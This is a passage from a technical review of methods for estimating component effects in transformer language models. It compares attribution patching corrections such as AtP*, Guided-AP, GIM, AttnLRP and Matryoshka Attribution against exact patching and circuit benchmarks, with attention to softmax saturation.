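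Zhang and Wang also ran AtP*, which they had to rebuild from its description because no official code exists. On Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error for head outputs from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. For neurons, AtP* reduced the median error from 35.2% to 33.8%, and their correction reduced it to 11.7%. The rebuilt version changes the backward pass through the softmax, whereas the softmax correction that Kramár and colleagues define changes only the estimates for queries and keys, so these results don't test the original correction. Zhang and Wang also describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues.

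One of Zhang and Wang's experiments does include queries and keys. They scored edges for a circuit benchmark, and GPT-2's total of 32,491 edges counts the inputs to each head's query, key and value separately. In five of six combinations of model and task, the five-step correction gave better circuits than either a single gradient or EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 for recovered performance and the five-step correction scored 2.15. These scores are for whole circuits, so they don't show how accurate the estimates were for edges into queries and keys. Measuring that accuracy directly would require patching queries and keys exactly and comparing the results with estimates that correct only the softmax and estimates that correct only what follows it.

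### Learning from a few exact patches

An October 2026 paper by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, which shares two authors with the Hessian study, takes a different approach. Their method, Guided-AP, runs a fixed number of exact patches and uses the errors they reveal to adjust the remaining estimates. It relies on the observation that, on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign.

For each MLP layer the budget is 256 patches. The method sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and draws a pilot sample of 64 evenly from the groups. It spends the other 192 patches on the largest remaining estimates. If $S$ is the set of patched neurons, the final values are

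$$\tilde I(n) = \begin{cases} I(n) & n \in S \\ \hat I(n) + \operatorname{median}_{j \in \text{pilot}}\big(I(j) - \hat I(j)\big) & n \notin S \end{cases}$$

so every unchecked neuron gets the same small shift. Using the median keeps a few very large errors in the pilot from distorting it.

Guided-AP had a lower average error than using all the computing time for exact patches of the largest estimates. Over 14,336 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. The pilot has to be representative. Shifting by the median error of the largest estimates instead increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma.

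They also compared Guided-AP with other corrections on 30 groups of prompts per task. Error here is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B neurons | IOI | Facts | Agreement | Seconds per layer, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| With exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 2.6 |
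| AtP* with exact patches | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% | 3.5 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125.2 |

Because these are neurons, the softmax part of AtP* has nothing to correct, so the comparison tests GradDrop. The table also shows that correcting 256 neurons individually with curvature took seven times as long as using the budget for exact patches, and was less accurate. Running integrated gradients on those 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336.

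A correction can lower the average error without revealing the components whose effects the gradient underestimates because of saturation. Plain attribution patching was already within 2% here, and nearly all of the ten largest effects were found with or without the shift. The common shift reflects the typical error, so it would hardly change the estimate for a component like the noise query in the three-token head, which had an estimate of 0.17 and an effect of 1.68. If 192 other components had larger estimates, such a component could be found only through the pilot, and a pilot of 64 among 14,336 components would include it about once in 220 tries.

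A second version of Guided-AP corrects its estimates with errors measured on earlier prompts of the same task, assuming that each component's error recurs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang exactly patched attention heads 1,600 times over 50 calibration prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. But it increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, which they attribute partly to how they chose what to patch.

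The exact patches went to the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, so on factual completion only 13–18% of heads ever received one. A head whose query-driven effects stay hidden on every prompt would probably not be among them, even though this version could learn to correct such a recurring false negative. The same 1,600 patches, spread evenly over the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, would have covered every head at least once.

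## Corrections that change the backward pass

A gradient method can also keep its single backward pass and change the rule that carries the gradient through the softmax. This takes almost no extra computation. But the result is no longer the derivative of the model's output, so we have to work out separately what each rule estimates.

### A softer softmax for the gradient

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), released in 2025 and revised in 2026, to counter attention self-repair. In self-repair, score gradients nearly vanish because the attended tokens contribute equally. They compare such tokens to two soldiers in a firing squad who each fire a fatal shot. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes it look as if neither matters.

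The forward pass in GIM is the ordinary one. In the backward pass, GIM recomputes each softmax with the scores divided by a temperature $T = 2$ and puts the flatter weights into the usual formula:

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/T}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} \;\rightarrow\; \tilde p_j\Big(c_j - \sum_i \tilde p_i c_i\Big)$$

At a temperature of 2, each weight becomes proportional to its square root, so small weights grow and tokens with different contributions enter the comparison. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.495 and a contribution of 1, and a third has a weight of 0.01 and a contribution of 0. Removing either of the first two lowers the output by 0.01, while removing both lowers it by 0.99. The ordinary score gradient for each of these two tokens is 0.005, and the modified gradient is 0.031.

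The rule also raises the gradient in a head that is saturated on a sink, although self-repair is not the cause there. The size of the increase depends on whether the code includes the factor of $1/T$ that comes from differentiating a softmax of $s/T$. For a patch that raises A's score by 6 in the three-token head, the estimate is 0.58 with the factor and 1.15 without it. The plain gradient gives 0.18, and the exact change is 1.69. PyHealth, a software library for health-care models, includes its own version of GIM, and according to comments in its code, the original implementation leaves the factor out.

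GIM also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. Otherwise, when one component shrinks, normalisation amplifies the others and hides part of that component's effect. In addition, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations that may depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query $4X$ and a key $5X$ with $X = 3$. Setting $X$ to zero changes their product by 180, but the gradient times the change in $X$ gives 360, because it counts the full 180 once through the query and again through the key.

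Halving the gradient corrects the estimate for $X$ but makes the estimate for the query alone too small. Setting only the query to zero changes the product by 180. The plain gradient gives exactly that value, while the halved gradient gives 90. A query's gradient passes through two such products, one between attention weights and values and one between queries and keys, so the default settings on PyPI's *GIM* page multiply query and key gradients by 0.25 and value gradients by 0.5.

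| Rise in A's score | Exact change in the metric | Plain gradient | Temperature rule alone | With GIM's division by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0030 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.29 |

The temperature rule alone gives an estimate that is six times too high for the smallest patch and about a third too low for the largest. It computes the score gradient of a different head, with the same contributions but every score halved. The rule doesn't use the noise prompt to choose where to evaluate the gradient, so it can't distinguish a patch that redirects the head from one that barely moves it. The QK fix can, because it recomputes the softmax with the noise query.

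Halving the scores also leaves some saturation. If a head's gradients are of order $\varepsilon$, the temperature rule makes them of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the sharper version of the three-token head, where BOS has a weight of 0.9999, a rise of 11 in A's score changes the metric by 1.72. The plain estimate is 0.0023. The temperature rule raises it to 0.22, which is still too low by a factor of about eight.

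In a long text, the same temperature flattens attention much more. If BOS has 98% of the weight and 999 other tokens share the rest equally, a temperature of 2 cuts its weight to 18%. Edin and colleagues chose 2 using one model, Gemma-2 2B, and two datasets. They later found that each pair of model and dataset has its own best temperature and that very high temperatures make the results worse. As the temperature grows without bound, every token gets the same weight, whatever the original attention pattern. Equal weights would give an estimate of 3.33 for the rise of 6 in the three-token head, although the metric can rise by at most 1.975.

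### Self-repair in trained models

To find self-repair in trained models, Edin and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient and kept the attention rows containing any of the top 1% of these products. From those, they selected rows where at least two tokens each had more than 1% of the weight and where those tokens' contributions were similar, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. Every input had such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

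The counts don't show what share of attention rows is affected, because they have no denominator and the average input length ranges from 78 tokens in one dataset to 1,184 in another. The search measured only self-repair, so the counts also leave out most heads that are saturated on a sink. The three-token head, for example, would probably fail the first test, because BOS contributes nothing and A's product is only 0.03. It would certainly fail the last test, because BOS contributes 0 and A contributes 2.

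In the selected rows, Edin and colleagues compared the effect of removing the two largest scores together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The joint effect was consistently larger. This was likely given how the rows were selected, since tokens with similar contributions can replace each other, but it confirms that gradients can identify such rows. The temperature rule tracked the joint effect more closely than plain gradients did, and the same held for sets of three scores in the two models they tested. This comparison is not an independent test, because they developed the rule partly by trying techniques until one approximated joint removal well.

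Edin and colleagues write that joint removal is the right target only when the change under study would alter several interacting scores at once, and that they "naively assumed" it always would. That assumption suits a query patch, but not a patch to a single key, which changes only one score per row.

### Circuits on a common benchmark

The main evidence for GIM comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits. It uses four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed noise prompt.

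As in the tests of EAP-IG, the benchmark keeps the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the edges as a circuit $\mathcal{C}_k$ and puts noise activations on the rest. It then measures the logit difference $m$ between the right and wrong answers. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, known as the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR):

$$f(\mathcal{C}_k) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk$$

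Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. In practice, the benchmark computes the area from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit matches the model. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out edges working against the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the model does.

A companion measure, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. The ranking for CMD uses the absolute values of the scores.

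| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 on IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching of single edges | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

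GIM's average CPR is more than twice that of edge attribution patching, but on CMD the two are almost equal. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM better distinguishes edges that support the answer from those that oppose it. They also consider CMD flawed because it penalises a method for including strong opposing edges. Both points may be right, but GIM's large advantage is then in building circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which is not evidence that it reproduces the model's behaviour much better.

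### Which of the three changes helps

GIM combines three changes, and Edin and colleagues tested each one separately only on a different task, ranking input tokens. They scored the rankings on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output as they replace tokens with whitespace one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average fall when they start with the lowest-ranked, so lower is better. The averages below cover five models and six datasets.

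| Backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Plain gradient with the temperature rule | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| GIM without the halving rule | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| GIM without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without the temperature rule | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Complete GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Most of the gain comes from halving the gradients and freezing normalisation. The temperature rule adds little to the other two and does not help on its own. Exceptions include Qwen-2.5 3B on a hate-speech dataset, where removing the rule raised sufficiency from 0.51 to 0.91.

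Edin and colleagues expect these results to carry over to circuits because both tasks use the same gradients. But they did not rerun MIB with each change removed, and the temperature rule might matter more on that benchmark, where many edges lead directly into queries and keys. Without that test, the MIB score is weak evidence that changing the softmax gradient helps.

### Why GIM does badly on single heads

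Zhang and Wang tested GIM against exact patches of single attention heads and got the opposite result. GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For the five heads with the largest effects, GIM raised the average error on IOI from 18.1% to 54.7% in GPT-2 and from 19.8% to 30.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was the "greater-than" task in GPT-2, where GIM lowered the error from 44.1% to 41.4% but still identified fewer of the most important heads.

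Because this test patches head outputs, GIM can change the estimates only through later layers. Suppose a head's output affects the answer only through the values of one later head, whose attention stays fixed, and the rest of the network is linear. The plain gradient is exact in this case, and GIM halves it. An exact patch also includes how the normalisation layers respond, which GIM deliberately leaves out. These two changes to the gradient would produce large errors in magnitude even if no softmax were saturated.

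Zhang and Wang conclude that accuracy on edges and accuracy on components are distinct objectives. The distinction between joint and single interventions is sharper. In the example with two equal tokens, a method that assigned each token an effect of about 0.5 would overestimate the effect of removing either one alone, which is 0.01, by a factor of 50. It would still be better for building a circuit, because MIB replaces everything outside the circuit at once, and a ranking that put both tokens near the bottom could remove them together.

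The scores for exact patching support this explanation. Exact patching measures the effect of each single edge without approximation error, yet on Qwen-2.5 it scored well below GIM on both tasks, so more accurate estimates of single effects would not have closed the gap. A high MIB score therefore doesn't show that a method finds the queries and keys that attribution patching misses, and a method with large errors on single heads may still build good circuits.

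### Relevance propagation with frozen weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output, dividing it among the components of each layer so that the shares, called relevance, add up to the same total in every layer. Applying LRP to attention requires a rule for the attention weights. CP-LRP, a 2022 version by Ali and colleagues, treats the weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values.

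Freezing the attention weights discards every effect that runs through a query or key, so the resulting attribution can't explain why a head attends where it does. In the three-token head, the estimate for the noise query is zero, whereas the plain gradient gives 0.17. An earlier MLP that acts only through that query also gets zero. The discarded effect may still be small on average, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that 90% of the whole-vector effect survived freezing in small models.

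AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the second half through the softmax. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the rule, which in the notation used here is

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(p_j) - p_j \sum_i R(p_i)\Big)$$

where $R$ is the relevance of a score or weight. The share reaching weight $p_j$ is half of $p_j c_j$, if we compute the contribution $c_j$ by the same backward rules and ignore a small constant that prevents division by zero. Substituting this gives

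$$R(s_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_j\, p_j\,(c_j - \bar c)$$

This is half the score times the ordinary score gradient, so AttnLRP still passes relevance to the queries and keys, but saturation still shrinks it. The relevance also depends on the absolute size of the scores, whereas the softmax depends only on the differences between them. If BOS has a score of 0 in the three-token head, A's score has a relevance of −0.06. Adding 4.18 to all three scores doesn't change the head's behaviour, but it brings A's score, and therefore its relevance, to zero.

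The equal split has a similar problem, because its scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. give the example of 2 × 3 × 4. Multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6, even though setting any one of them to zero changes the product by 24. GIM's halving rule would give the same uneven results. You et al. also trained a small image classifier with linear attention and computed the same function in two orders. The AttnLRP scores from the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

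AttnLRP and GIM share the halving rule, but AttnLRP has no temperature rule. In Edin and colleagues' token rankings, both methods averaged 0.69 on comprehensiveness over the 30 combinations where both ran. GIM was slightly better on sufficiency, where lower is better, averaging 0.36 compared with 0.39 for AttnLRP. This is further evidence that the temperature rule accounts for little of GIM's gain.

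You et al. compared the frozen rule with AttnLRP in BERT, a model that reads whole texts and here classifies their sentiment. They judged both methods against leave-one-out, which masks a single token and records the change in the output. On SST, a dataset of short movie-review sentences, the frozen rule's scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews from IMDB, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.26 and 0.25.

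You et al. then froze the attention weights in only some of BERT's 12 layers. The largest gains came from middle and late layers, and on SST, freezing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10. Several of these layers spread their attention fairly evenly, so near-hard attention is an unlikely explanation for the gains. You et al. suggest that when scores are large but similar, the softmax's local slope poorly predicts the effect of removing a token entirely. Including an inaccurate estimate of the effect through the attention weights can then be worse than leaving it out. However, the two methods also differ in whether they split attribution equally between weights and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax.

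The ranking of the methods again depends on whether the test removes tokens individually or cumulatively. You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant, and measured the gap between the resulting outputs. On SST, AttnLRP scored 0.83 and the frozen rule 0.79, the reverse of their order on leave-one-out. Rankings from exact leave-one-out scored only 0.78 on SST, and on IMDB they scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for the frozen rule. As with single-edge patching on MIB, ranking by exact individual effects did not give the best results for joint removal.

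RelP (relevance patching), proposed by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues in 2025, applies such rules to circuit discovery. Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that improve circuit faithfulness, but they left it out of their single-head comparison because it works at a different granularity. On a saturated head, RelP's behavior depends on how it treats the attention weights. A rule that freezes them gives a query no relevance, and one that keeps the softmax slope gives it very little.

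### A linear stand-in for the softmax

Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, replaced the softmax with a linear function of the scores. Their relative attention for token $j$ is its score minus the average score of the other $n-1$ tokens:

$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l \ne j} s_l$$

This function never saturates. Raising A's score by 6 raises its relative attention by 6, whatever the starting scores. The estimate is exact for how strongly the scores favour A, but not for how much attention A receives or how the metric changes. Raising A's score from 0 to 1 counts as much as raising it from 4 to 5, although in the three-token head the second increase moves far more attention weight.

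Any token with more than an equal share of the attention weight has positive relative attention, but a token with less than an equal share can have it too. If BOS has a score of 10, A has 5 and 98 other tokens have 0, A's relative attention is 4.9, even though it receives only 0.7% of the weight and an equal share would be 1%. The average score is low because most tokens have low scores, while the softmax depends mainly on the highest scores.

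Because relative attention is linear, Franco and Crovella could divide it exactly among directions in the head's combined query-key matrix and then among the earlier components that write along those directions. They kept the smallest sets that added up to the total. This gives a circuit for a single prompt without needing a noise prompt. The later ACC++ method dropped the linear function.

On IOI prompts, the method also found control signals, Franco and Crovella's term for signals that produce attention sinks. These are on the side of the token receiving attention in GPT-2 and on the side of the attending token in Gemma-2 2B. The GPT-2 result fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that the first token's key is central to that model's sink. The difference between the models may also matter for patching, because a signal at the attending position can change with the prompt, while one in a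 fixed first token cannot.

### Learning the ranking directly

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) trains directly for a circuit that works when everything else changes. The method learns one score per component. Each training step draws a random circuit size and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to that size. Each component's activation becomes a mixture of its recomputed value and its noise value, weighted by its mask value. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its clean answer.

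The method uses the ordinary backward pass but changes where it takes the gradients, because each step runs the real softmax on a different mixture of clean and noise activations. Some mixtures can put a head partway through a switch in attention, where its gradient is large. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average and up to a constant, the scores of a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets each score adapt to the others, so the result is a ranking for joint interventions, not an estimate of any single effect.

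On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, the method averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, it was significantly better than every baseline that Arora and colleagues ran, including GIM and AttnLRP.

The size of the lead also shows a weakness in CPR. A circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would score 1, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more than the model does. Arora and colleagues point out that faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one size can offset a poor one at another. CPR also measures area on a linear scale, so circuits with up to a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the range.

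They therefore add a measure called compactness, which records how often the circuit ranks the clean answer above the noise answer. It spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, so small circuits have more influence. Their method also performed well on this measure.

These results don't show that the method finds saturated heads that gradients miss, because the benchmark scores whole circuits. Arora and colleagues also found that MLPs drove the differences between this method's component rankings on MIB and those of the baselines.
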